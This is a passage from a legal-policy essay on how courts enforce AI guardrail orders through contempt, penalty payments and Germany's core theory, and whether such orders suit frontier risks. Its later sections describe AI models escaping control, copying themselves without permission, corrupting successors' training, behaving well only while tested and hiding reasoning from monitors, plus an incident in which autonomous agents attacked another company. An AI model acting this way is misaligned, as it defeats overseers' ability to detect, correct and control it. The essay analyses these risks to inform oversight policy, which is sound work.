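*Taggart* concerned a bankruptcy order, but the Supreme Court took the rule from the general law of injunctions, and the Ninth Circuit now applies the rule to injunctions. A company in an American contempt hearing can therefore escape contempt if it read an unclear order reasonably, even if the judge prefers another reading. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the doubt was about Grok's safeguards, and it helped Offlimits obtain an order.

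### One failure in a thousand

Suppose an order requires a developer to "maintain effective guardrails" against giving out people's home addresses. The plaintiff sends 1,000 requests, and the chatbot gives out one address.

A contempt motion would probably fail. A reasonable person could call a guardrail effective if it stops 99.9% of requests, so there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order forbids a 0.1% failure rate. The developer could also present its tests and repairs as evidence of substantial compliance. Yet if the chatbot received a million such requests a month, it would still give out about 1,000 addresses, and the order would not protect the people who lived there.

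A numerical limit removes doubt about what the order means, but the plaintiff still needs enough evidence of a breach. If the order allowed one failure in 10,000 requests, a guardrail that exactly met the limit would still have about a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in a test of 1,000, so one failure is far from clear and convincing proof. Ten failures in 10,000 requests would be much stronger evidence. Assuming the requests were independent, a guardrail at the limit would fail ten or more times in only about one in nine million such tests.

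The developer would then have to argue that it had taken every reasonable step and still could not meet the limit. This defence would probably fail if its internal records showed that engineers had found the fault months earlier and left it alone because the repair would slow the chatbot down. Many judges would see no reason for a sanction if the engineers had fixed the fault within two days of finding it.

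### OpenAI and the "io" announcement

OpenAI has already defended itself against one contempt motion, in its trademark case with the startup IYO over the name "io". On 20 June 2025, Judge Thompson ordered OpenAI to stop using the name while the case was pending. OpenAI took down a web page announcing its $6.5 billion purchase of io Products, the hardware startup co-founded by former Apple designer Jony Ive. It posted a new version nearly three weeks after the order, and IYO accused it of "brazenly" violating the ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Ive Accused of ‘Brazenly’ Violating ‘io’ Trademark Ban* (2025).

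At the hearing on 9 September, Judge Thompson agreed that the new announcement's language was similar to the old one's. But she repeatedly asked IYO for clear and convincing evidence of a violation, and questioned whether the post marketed any actual products (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions at Hearing in ‘io’ Trademark Suit*, 2025). The next day she ruled that IYO had not shown a breach, so she did not need to consider sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dodges Sanctions for Website Post in ‘io’ Trademark Suit*, 2025).

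The contempt motion failed because of the order's scope. The order covered the use of "io" to market or sell products related to IYO's, and a merger announcement arguably did neither. When the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in December, it cited the failed motion as evidence that the order was narrow. IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Trademark Injunction Against OpenAI Company* (2025) reports that the ban reached only products "sufficiently similar" to IYO's "audio computer", a voice-controlled wearable device.

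A narrow order was easier for IYO to defend on appeal but harder to enforce against the announcement. A plaintiff suing an AI company faces the same tradeoff. An order against reproducing the lyrics of 499 named songs would probably survive an appeal, but it would not cover a translation of one of them unless its text included translations.

### Apple and the 27% commission

Apple was held in contempt in the same federal district for violating an order that was also short. The games company Epic had sued over Apple's ban on app developers directing customers to cheaper ways of paying outside the App Store. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Apple from "prohibiting" developers from including buttons, links or other calls to action for that purpose.

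Apple allowed the links in January 2024 but made them almost worthless to developers. It charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them, compared with its usual 30% on purchases inside an app. Developers also had to pay another company to process the payment, which cost more than the 3% they saved. They could show the link only once, in one of five approved wordings, and the permitted button had to blend into its background. Customers who tapped it saw a full-screen warning, which Apple's staff had discussed how to make "scarier". The judge found no evidence that any developer had used the scheme to sell through its own payment system.

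Epic went back to court two months later. Six days of hearings in May 2024 made the judge suspect that Apple was hiding its real reasons, so she ordered it to produce every document about the decision. Apple claimed that many were confidential legal advice, but it withdrew or lost most of those claims. The documents showed that Apple had calculated how much inconvenience would make outside links unprofitable for developers. They also showed that Apple had chosen its commission by July 2023, although it justified the commission with a consultants' report dated January 2024. After three more days of hearings, the judge held Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025 and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation.

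The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025, in an opinion reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Apple argued that the injunction did not mention commissions. The court agreed, but held that a large enough commission could "prohibit" links in practice. It also held that a party can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction while obeying its literal words. It reasoned that otherwise a company could keep inventing new schemes, and the plaintiff would need a new injunction each time.

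The outcomes in the two cases differed partly because of the evidence. IYO's evidence was a web page that a reasonable person could think the order permitted, while Epic had internal documents showing that Apple designed its response to defeat the order. The Ninth Circuit allowed the judge to consider Apple's bad faith, and noted that a company cannot claim an honest misunderstanding if its own records contradict it.

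An AI company could evade a guardrail order in much the same way. For example, a company ordered to keep a filter on its chatbot could add a "creative mode" that lets any user switch the filter off. It would arguably have maintained the filter while defeating its purpose. If a slide deck compared several designs and recommended this one because it would lose the least traffic, the plaintiff would probably obtain the deck. The Ninth Circuit protects a document that mixes legal and business advice only if its primary purpose is legal, and it held that Apple's presentations about complying with the injunction were mainly about revenue.

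The Supreme Court may end this way of enforcing an order. On 30 June 2026 it agreed to decide whether a judge can find contempt for a breach of an injunction's spirit when the text doesn't mention the conduct, or whether the order must clearly and unambiguously forbid it (U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026)). Apple says other appeals courts already require the clearer wording. The argument is scheduled for 11 January 2027, according to the court's docket (*Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026)).

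Even if Apple wins, it may still be in contempt over some of its restrictions, because the Ninth Circuit found that the invisible buttons and fixed wordings also broke the injunction's literal terms. The effect on AI guardrails could be larger. Ninth Circuit precedent binds Judge Lee's court, so the publishers can currently argue that an update violates the purpose of the lyrics stipulation. Without that argument, they would depend on words such as "consistent" and "materially". In *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*, Crowell & Moring expects the decision to affect both injunctions that judges impose and those that companies accept in settlements with the federal government.

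### Sanctions and repairs

Judge Gonzalez Rogers permanently barred Apple from charging any commission on outside purchases, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that part of her sanction. It reasoned that a civil sanction must either compensate the plaintiff or coerce the company into complying, and that a company must be able to end a coercive sanction by complying. Apple could do nothing to lift a permanent ban, which made it a punishment. A court that wants to punish has to use criminal contempt, which requires a higher standard of proof and, for serious penalties, a jury.

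The Ninth Circuit suggested banning commissions only until Apple proposed a reasonable one and the judge approved it. The same approach would suit a failed guardrail. A judge could order a company to switch off image editing until an independent tester confirmed that the guardrail met the required failure rate. A permanent ban, imposed because the company had disobeyed, would have the same defect as the ban on commissions.

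A fine can work in the same way if it grows until the company complies. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington held Twitter, now X, in contempt for delaying its response to a search warrant for Donald Trump's account. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. If it had taken eight days, it would have owed $12.75 million.

A contempt ruling can also make a vague order more specific. Judge Gonzalez Rogers replaced the word "prohibiting" with specific rules for Apple about the links' design, the warning and how customers reach the developer's website. The Ninth Circuit kept most of these rules but let Apple stop developers from making their links more prominent than its own. Similarly, if a judge found that a company had breached a duty to keep "effective" guardrails, she could add a maximum failure rate and a test.

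These repairs are slow. IYO waited two months for a ruling on its motion, while Epic waited more than 13 months and is still defending the ruling it won. An AI company may release several new models in that time, so a guardrail order needs to include some protection that takes effect before the judge rules on contempt.

### Penalties fixed in advance

Courts in the Netherlands and Germany state the financial risk of a breach in the order itself, but in different ways.

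| | American civil contempt | Dutch penalty payment | German fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the court sets the sum | After it finds a breach | In the original order | After each breach, up to a limit in the order |
| Who receives the money | The plaintiff if it is compensation, otherwise usually the government | The claimant | The state |
| Main defences | A fair ground of doubt, or substantial compliance | The ban does not clearly cover the act, or compliance was impossible | The act was outside the ban, or the company was not at fault |

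Under the Dutch system, if Offlimits believes Grok has breached the March 2026 order, it can start collecting the penalty without first going to court, and xAI would have to ask a judge to stop it. Offlimits would still have to prove the breach if xAI contested it. Dutch courts also apply a broadly worded ban only when nobody could seriously doubt that it covers the act, a rule much like the one in *Taggart*.

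The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) applies the penalty of €100,000 a day and the €10 million cap separately to xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company, although Golunova mentions only one cap. Offlimits could therefore collect at most €300,000 a day and €30 million in total. Each company would reach its cap after 100 days of breach, consecutive or not. The two X companies owe nothing for Grok's failures if they stop offering Grok on X while the failures continue, but they do owe the penalty if they fail to confirm their compliance in writing.

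xAI owes €100,000 for each day it breaches the order, whether Grok produces one forbidden image that day or 100,000. Even if all of the estimated 3 million sexualised images that Grok produced in 11 days had breached the order, xAI would have owed €1.1 million, or about 37 cents an image. A daily penalty is therefore harsh on a company whose guardrail fails once a week and lenient on one with no guardrail. Minnesota's law has the opposite effect because it sets penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, so a few dozen images could cost more than the cap on xAI's total Dutch penalty.

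A large developer could afford these sums. In January 2026 xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, and the full €30 million would be less than 0.2% of that. A company that cared only about money could keep a feature running if it earned more than €100,000 a day, and the penalty would stop growing after 100 days. Offlimits would then have to ask a court for a new penalty. Collecting the money abroad could also be difficult, because American courts often refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

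The penalty may still influence xAI, because its managers would have to explain an open breach to regulators in Brussels and elsewhere who can impose much larger fines, and each payment would give later plaintiffs evidence. But a court that wants the penalty itself to change the company's decision should set it above what the feature earns, and either leave out the cap or raise the penalty each week the breach continues.

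xAI may also ask the Dutch court to reduce or cancel the penalty if compliance proves impossible. Offlimits could answer that xAI can always comply by removing the function.

### A reworded false statement in Germany

A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so a ban on one exact sentence would achieve little. German courts dealt with a similar problem long before chatbots, when newspapers and advertisers repeated banned claims with a few words changed.

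On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact says it receives no state money, and xAI gave the court no evidence to the contrary. On 23 September the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order without a hearing, published as LG Hamburg's *Unterlassungsanspruch* (2025). The judges held xAI responsible for the statements, even though an AI had written them, because xAI had presented them on Grok's account as its own.

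The order quotes the whole post and forbids xAI to spread the underlined parts "as happened" on Grok's account. The court can fine xAI up to €250,000 for each breach, or order detention if it cannot collect the fine. The ban appears to cover only a few words, but heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes xAI's duty more broadly, as ensuring that Grok no longer falsely claims that taxpayers finance Campact.

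That broader description is probably right because, under the core theory (*Kerntheorie*) in German law, a ban covers both the quoted statement and any variation with the same essential content. If Grok wrote that "Campact lives on taxpayers' money", xAI would probably be in breach, although the original post referred to federal funds rather than taxpayers. If Grok wrote that Campact was too close to the Green Party, that would be a different claim, and Campact would need a new order. Some cases in between are harder, such as an answer that Campact "has been accused of" taking state money. The court can fine xAI only for content that it has already judged unlawful, so a doubtful variation should fall outside the ban.

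Under the core theory, a judge can ban one proven example and leave close variants to the enforcement stage. This answers the objection that nobody can list every forbidden output in advance. It works well for factual claims, because people can compare their meaning across different wordings. It would work less well for a duty to avoid encouraging delusions, because two conversations can do the same harm with hardly any content in common.

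A court can also define the banned claim by its meaning from the start, instead of tying the order to one quoted answer. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), a Munich Regional Court judgment about a search engine's AI-generated summaries, does this by forbidding the operator to claim that a company commits fraud or is known for dubious business practices. It is also an interim order and carries the same maximum fine.

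To obtain a fine, Campact would also have to show that xAI was at fault, for example by failing to take reasonable precautions. A filter that usually worked might be a defence, much like substantial compliance in the United States. Campact would first have to learn of the repeat, which is easy on X's public pages and nearly impossible in a private chat. After the order, heise asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact and got the correct answer, along with a statement that Grok respects the law and adjusts its responses accordingly. The correct answer is slight evidence that xAI had fixed the problem, but the statement is not evidence, because a language model can generate it whether or not anyone has changed the model.

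### Changing an order

A company that finds an order unworkable must ask the court to change it and must obey it in the meantime. The leading American case is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed in a consent decree to build a jail with one inmate per cell. The number of inmates then grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The lower courts refused because he had not shown a "grievous wrong", a standard from an older case.

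The Supreme Court replaced that standard with a more flexible one. A party that wants to modify a decree must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and the new terms must fit that change. New facts may be enough if they make compliance much harder, create unforeseen obstacles or make the order harmful to the public. A party normally cannot rely on events it expected when it agreed to the decree.

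*Rufo* concerned a final decree. Judges have more freedom to revise an interim order, as Judge Patel did when Napster's file-name filter failed, but the Ninth Circuit still expects a significant change before a court modifies a preliminary injunction. A new version of Claude would be unlikely to qualify, since the lyrics stipulation expressly provides for new models. A new method of attack might qualify if Anthropic could stop it only by refusing most questions about music. The *Cox* decision changed the law, but probably not enough to justify a modification, because the publishers still have a claim that Anthropic itself infringes through Claude's outputs.

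Apple's experience shows the danger of waiting to challenge an order. In September 2024, after the first hearings had gone badly, Apple asked the judge to lift the injunction. She refused in the same ruling that held the company in contempt. The Ninth Circuit held that Apple had lost the right to raise some objections, including one about free speech, because it could have made them in its first appeal. An AI company that thinks a guardrail order restricts protected speech should therefore object when the court makes the order. If it is only unsure whether an update is allowed, it can ask the judge before releasing the update.

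### How an order ends

A company's duty can continue after it replaces the model. The Grok order bans a function, so it applies to whatever model xAI uses, but an order that names one version becomes useless when the company retires that version.

A company may also argue that the dispute is over because it has stopped the conduct, as OpenAI did after dropping the name "io". *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that such a company must make it absolutely clear that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. IYO had found eight trademark applications for similar names by a company called Weynorth Limited, and OpenAI would not say whether it had any connection with that company. At the hearing, the defendants said the applications had been abandoned four days earlier, which was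 too late for the judge to consider. Bloomberg Law reported that she also called it a "red flag" that OpenAI's promise seemed to last only until January 2027, about a month before OpenAI might launch its device.

By the same reasoning, a developer could not end an order just by announcing that its newest model refuses the forbidden requests. It would need to offer something harder to reverse, such as a binding promise that covers later models and requires a test before each release.

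An interim order normally ends when the judge dismisses the case after a settlement, unless the dismissal preserves the order's terms. A final judgment also ends it, and the company's duty lapses unless the plaintiff wins and the judge replaces the order with a permanent injunction. German and Dutch interim orders can last longer, staying in force for years if nobody challenges them or obtains a judgment in a full case.

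The final judgment can also affect penalties for earlier breaches. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff loses the right to compensation for civil contempt if the injunction was wrongly issued, but that criminal punishment for disobeying it can still stand. A company that ignores an interim guardrail order and later wins at trial might therefore owe the plaintiff nothing for the breach, although it would have risked prosecution.

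## Whether such orders suit the risks of frontier models

The orders described above concern song lyrics, brand names, photographs altered to undress people, false statements and one man's account. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, also warn of larger dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that works against the people who run it. A promise to guard against those dangers is harder to define and check than Anthropic's promise about lyrics, and it is much less clear who would take a developer to court for breaking it.

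### What an order adds to a promise

Character.AI shows that a voluntary guardrail offers little protection when a company changes hands. Before the company entered bankruptcy proceedings, states were already investigating its treatment of children, and it had recently restricted minors' access to some chatbot features voluntarily. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that these limits were incomplete and not mandatory, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By late November, 42 were opposing the sale itself, ahead of an auction due on 1 December. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says that the buyer would also get the private chats of more than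 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

An order like the lyrics stipulation would have helped the states more, because it binds the company, covers later models, names an enforcer and can take effect before a finding of liability. But an order against Character.AI would have needed to name the company's successors, and a buyer might still have contested it, because bankruptcy courts often sell assets free of earlier claims.

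A company can also agree to more than a judge could impose. In *Local No. 93 v. Cleveland* (1986), minority firefighters sued Cleveland for discrimination in promotions, and the city accepted a consent decree with racial quotas for four years. The firefighters' union objected that federal law barred courts from ordering benefits for people who had not personally suffered discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this limit, whatever its extent, did not apply to a consent decree, because the city's duties came from its own agreement. A decree may therefore give "broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial."

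A consent decree must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear, fall within the general scope of the complaint, and further the aims of the law on which the plaintiff sued. The publishers and Anthropic could thus have agreed on quarterly tests of Claude's lyrics filter, which Judge Lee might never have ordered, but a duty about biological weapons would have been too far removed from copyright. Florida's suit against OpenAI would be a better basis for safety commitments, since it accuses the company of misrepresenting the safety of its product, and a settlement could plausibly require outside tests of every new model. *Local No. 93* concerned a final decree, but its reasoning rests on consent, so it should apply to an interim agreement too.

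The obvious weakness of such orders is that the company has to agree to them, and a company with a good defence has little reason to offer more than it already does.

### No plaintiff before a catastrophe

The rules on standing and irreparable harm work against a plaintiff who fears a rare disaster. Suppose experts agreed that a model had a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster, or about 6% over a three-year lawsuit. Most safety engineers would find that risk intolerable, but few judges would call the disaster likely. Many people could sue after the disaster, but a court order could no longer prevent it.

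State attorneys general can avoid part of this problem. Some laws, such as the medical licensing statute in the Pennsylvania case, let a state seek an injunction even if no one has been injured, and consumer protection laws let it sue over false claims about safety. Arizona has brought such a case, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. However, a company may be able to comply with an order against deception by withdrawing the claim without changing the model.

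Smaller incidents also leave victims who can sue. When OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face suffered an ordinary injury that supports some familiar legal claims. A company in that position could ask a judge to regulate how OpenAI contains its agents. It would have to show that another attack was likely, which is easier after the first one. Interim orders are therefore useful for learning from near misses, but they can do little about a danger that gives no warning.

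### Orders that protect and bind only the parties

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal courts probably have no power to issue "universal" injunctions, such as those that had blocked President Trump's order on birthright citizenship for everyone in the country, whether or not they had sued. According to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc*, an injunction may be no broader than necessary to give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing. The law firm Weil (2025) notes that judges can still grant nationwide relief when a plaintiff's complete relief requires it, or in a properly certified class action.

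The effect of *CASA* on an order against a chatbot company depends on whether the company can protect the plaintiff separately. OpenAI can block answers about one named woman, and Anthropic can filter one publisher's songs, so a federal judge should normally order nothing broader. But no filter can protect only the plaintiff from a virus that a model helps someone release. SCOTUSblog gives similar examples of relief that inevitably helps people outside the case, such as an order to end a nuisance or redraw a racially gerrymandered voting map. *CASA* should therefore be a small obstacle in the most serious cases. It also concerns the powers of federal courts, so a state judge in Florida doesn't have to follow it when applying state law.

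A more serious limit is that even an agreed decree cannot impose duties on someone who has not consented, as *Local No. 93* confirms. If OpenAI accepted strict tests for new models, its competitors could still release theirs without any such tests. A state could sue each of the few frontier companies in turn, and the first settlement might become a template for the others. That would take years, and it would probably not reach a foreign developer with no business in the United States.

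### Judges' limited technical knowledge

A judge who knows little about machine learning can rely on a court-appointed monitor. The judge only has to decide whether the company kept its promise, not design the guardrail. This works as long as well-informed people agree on the facts, but they may not.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data when it examined the company's August 2026 report on the risks of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a court order had required extra safeguards once models crossed that threshold, the judge would have had to choose between two careful assessments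 of much the same evidence.

At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said that inconsistent test methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. She also pointed out that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. An order could avoid some of these disputes by naming the test, the surrounding software and the person who decides borderline results, though neither an order nor a regulator could remove the underlying uncertainty.

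### Litigation slower than model releases

The publishers waited more than 13 months for their order against Anthropic, which released the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models during that time. If each new model had needed a new motion, the court would have kept falling behind. In Jane Doe's case, one account was locked four days after she filed her lawsuit, but most guardrails are more complex than locking an account.

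An order should cover every later model, as the lyrics order does, so that the slow process of obtaining it happens only once. Later disputes may still be slow. Outside reviews can also be slow. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date to which the findings applied, even though the company cooperated. A court order can work faster than that only if it requires the company to run a specified test before each release, without waiting for a complaint.

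### Outputs that are hard to define

Anyone can check whether a chatbot has reproduced a song's lyrics by comparing its answer with the original, but dangerous advice has no original to compare it with. An explanation of how a virus spreads might be useful to a nurse and redundant for a virologist, but a real help to someone planning an attack. A determined user can also split one forbidden question into 20 harmless-looking ones and ask them in separate conversations.

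Companies already have to decide which kinds of content to allow and which to block. The filters that Sharma and colleagues tested at Anthropic follow written rules for this. A judge could attach a sealed version of such rules to an order and let experts grade disputed answers. That would give the company fair notice, but the public would know less about what it had promised. It also wouldn't catch questions split across conversations, because each answer would pass the test. To catch those, the order would have to require the company to monitor accounts over time, which would intrude much more on users' privacy.

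### Dangers with no public output

Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, thinks that testing only a finished product such as ChatGPT misses some of the worst risks. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Long before release, a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, might copy itself onto the company's computers without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

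This is the hardest problem for orders like the lyrics one, which work because the publishers can type a question and read the answer. But courts also regulate what happens inside companies. Microsoft's technical committee read source code and interviewed staff, and a judge can order a company to keep records. An order could require an AI developer to preserve the logs of its agents' actions, let an inspector read them, and keep models in training off the live internet. OpenAI says it already does the last of these for frontier training, so that requirement could hold it to its current practice.

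An order of this kind would govern the company's precautions but leave open whether the model itself was safe, and a judge should not pretend to have settled that question.

### Which commitments fit

Such orders best suit the risk that a model reproduces known copyrighted text. The copyright owner can sue, a computer can compare most answers with the original, and investigators can test the product from outside. Mash-ups and short quotations could be disputed, but a word limit would settle many of those cases. A few failures are tolerable, so the order can set a realistic failure rate.

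Such orders suit **undressing images** almost as well. The person in the picture has an injury that money cannot repair, and usually a claim under existing law. A tester can see the failure without special training, and the company can switch off the function without seriously impairing the rest of the product. The main complication, as with Grok, is consent.

**Self-harm** is partly suited to such orders. Injured users and bereaved families have already sued, so there are plaintiffs who could seek one. A judge could order a chatbot to withhold instructions for suicide and show a crisis line when a user describes a plan. It is much harder to write a rule against making a desperate person feel worse. The same sentence can comfort one user and encourage another to self-harm, and the damage may come from weeks of conversation rather than one answer. A filter that ended every conversation about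 suicide would be easy to test, but it would turn away people asking for help.

**Weapons assistance** is also a partial fit, for nearly the opposite reasons. Experts can say with reasonable confidence whether an answer gives serious help with a chemical or biological weapon, and companies already run filters for it. But nobody has suffered an injury yet, and filing a successful prompt in open court would spread the method. The tolerable failure rate is also extremely low. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million independent requests, a tester would need about 3 million requests without a failure. Even that result might mislead, because attackers share what works, and one good method could defeat the filter every time. An order could sensibly require the company to keep the filter, test it against skilled attackers and repair it quickly, but not to guarantee that nobody will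 ever get through.

**Sabotage or deception by a model** is a poor fit for such orders. The developer would often be the first victim, and it would not sue itself. There may be no prohibited output to detect, and a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to look for such behaviour inside OpenAI over four months. They will ask whether training rewards subversion of safeguards, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question affects the others because, if a model can hide its reasoning, logs that show no subversion are weak evidence that it attempted none.

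If a judge turned those questions into a promise that a model "will not deceive", she could not apply the contempt test to it, because no one could say with enough certainty what counted as a breach. She could order the company to keep its monitoring on, report incidents and admit inspectors. That order would usefully govern the company's conduct, but the model's own behaviour would still be a research problem.

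### Company frameworks and invited evaluators

Most promises about frontier risks appear in safety frameworks, in which companies say what they will do as their models become more capable. A framework can cover sabotage and weapons before anyone sues. But the company writes and interprets the framework, and can rewrite it. When METR, an outside reviewer, thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold, it could only publish that opinion.

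In autumn 2026, the companies began to let outsiders see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access like an employee's. Six people work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories defined beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

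According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR was allowed to describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

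Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the promise not to veto findings answers part of the complaint. The point about authority still holds, because METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot make it change anything.

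OpenAI's programme is narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. This restriction is serious because Apollo is worried about those internal models.

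Conversations with staff are restricted too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can publish employees' statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes them independently. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

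These arrangements give evaluators far better information than the music publishers have about Claude, but unlike a court order, they provide no way to stop the company from backing out. A company settling an interim motion could combine the two by promising the judge to keep its evaluators on their present terms until the case ends. It would then need the judge's permission to dismiss them.

### Settlements and statutes

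Settlements with attorneys general have a similar strength, because a judge can make them binding. Meta's child-safety settlement of August 2026 was to take effect through a consent judgment that needed court approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A state can bargain for guardrails that protect all its residents, but it usually does so after the harm has occurred and after years of investigation.

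California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes duties on developers before any harm occurs. It applies mainly to those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. Reportable incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which is the danger court orders are least suited to address. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

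SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, but the company still decides what the framework contains. A vague framework is easier to obey than a precise one, so the law may encourage vagueness. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, report serious incidents and, in most cases, use independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act behind the code binds everyone who sells such models in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies under the act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 is the act's version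 of an interim commitment. It lets a company offer measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, even if no one has suffered an injury.

The federal government had nothing comparable in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three legislative proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. That liability would make interim orders easier to get, because anyone harmed by a runaway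 agent would have a clear claim against the developer. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

| Route | Clarity | Checking | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company writes and revises it | The company, and reviewers it invites | None by itself |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Terms set by agreement | Close access, with redactions | Publicity |
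| OpenAI's assessment pilots | A separate scope for each assessor | Selected models and records | Publicity, and complaints to a board committee |
| Settlement with attorneys general | As specific as the parties make it | A monitor, if the terms provide one | The states, through a court |
| SB 53 | Fixed reporting duties, but the company writes the framework | Reports to the state | Penalties, sought by California's attorney general |
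| EU code and AI Act | Detailed procedures, few numerical limits | The Commission, and usually outside evaluators | Fines, and binding commitments |
| Federal bills | Varies; none is law | Government evaluations | A regulator that could block models |
| Interim court order | As specific as its wording | Whoever the order names | The plaintiff, through contempt |

For the risks of weapons and sabotage, the European route seems better in principle than a lawsuit, because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt and apply the same rules to every company. Its record is too short to show whether regulators will do this in practice. An interim order is the better choice when a particular person or business faces a specific harm now. It can also keep a safeguard in place while legislators debate.

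### Making AI policy case by case

Chapman and colleagues expect courts to be central in shaping technology policy, and note that lawsuits helped shape regulation of tobacco, medicines and gambling. A judge works from evidence about an actual product, including internal documents that a legislature may never see. The judge can also correct a mistake in one case before it becomes a rule for the whole industry. As long as Congress has only proposals, the realistic alternative to a court order in much of the United States may be no binding rule.

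Critics can answer that litigation is a poor way to choose which risks to address. American publishers obtained a guardrail order about song lyrics before anyone obtained one about weapons, because the publishers had a clear claim and the money to pursue it. The people affected by an order are also often absent from the case. In *Local No. 93*, the union could at least object to the decree, though it could not block it. Millions of chatbot users would normally have no say in a settlement that removed a lawful function. Different courts could also impose incompatible requirements on the same model.

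These objections are strongest when a judge has to invent the policy, as Florida's demand about new models would require, and much weaker when the judge only enforces a specific commitment the company has already published. The company chose that policy itself, and knew more than any court about the burden it would impose. Legislators could make such cases easier to bring. SB 53 already penalises a large developer for departing from its own framework, and an amendment could expressly let a judge order the developer to follow it.

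## A sample order for dangerous model outputs, drafted clause by clause

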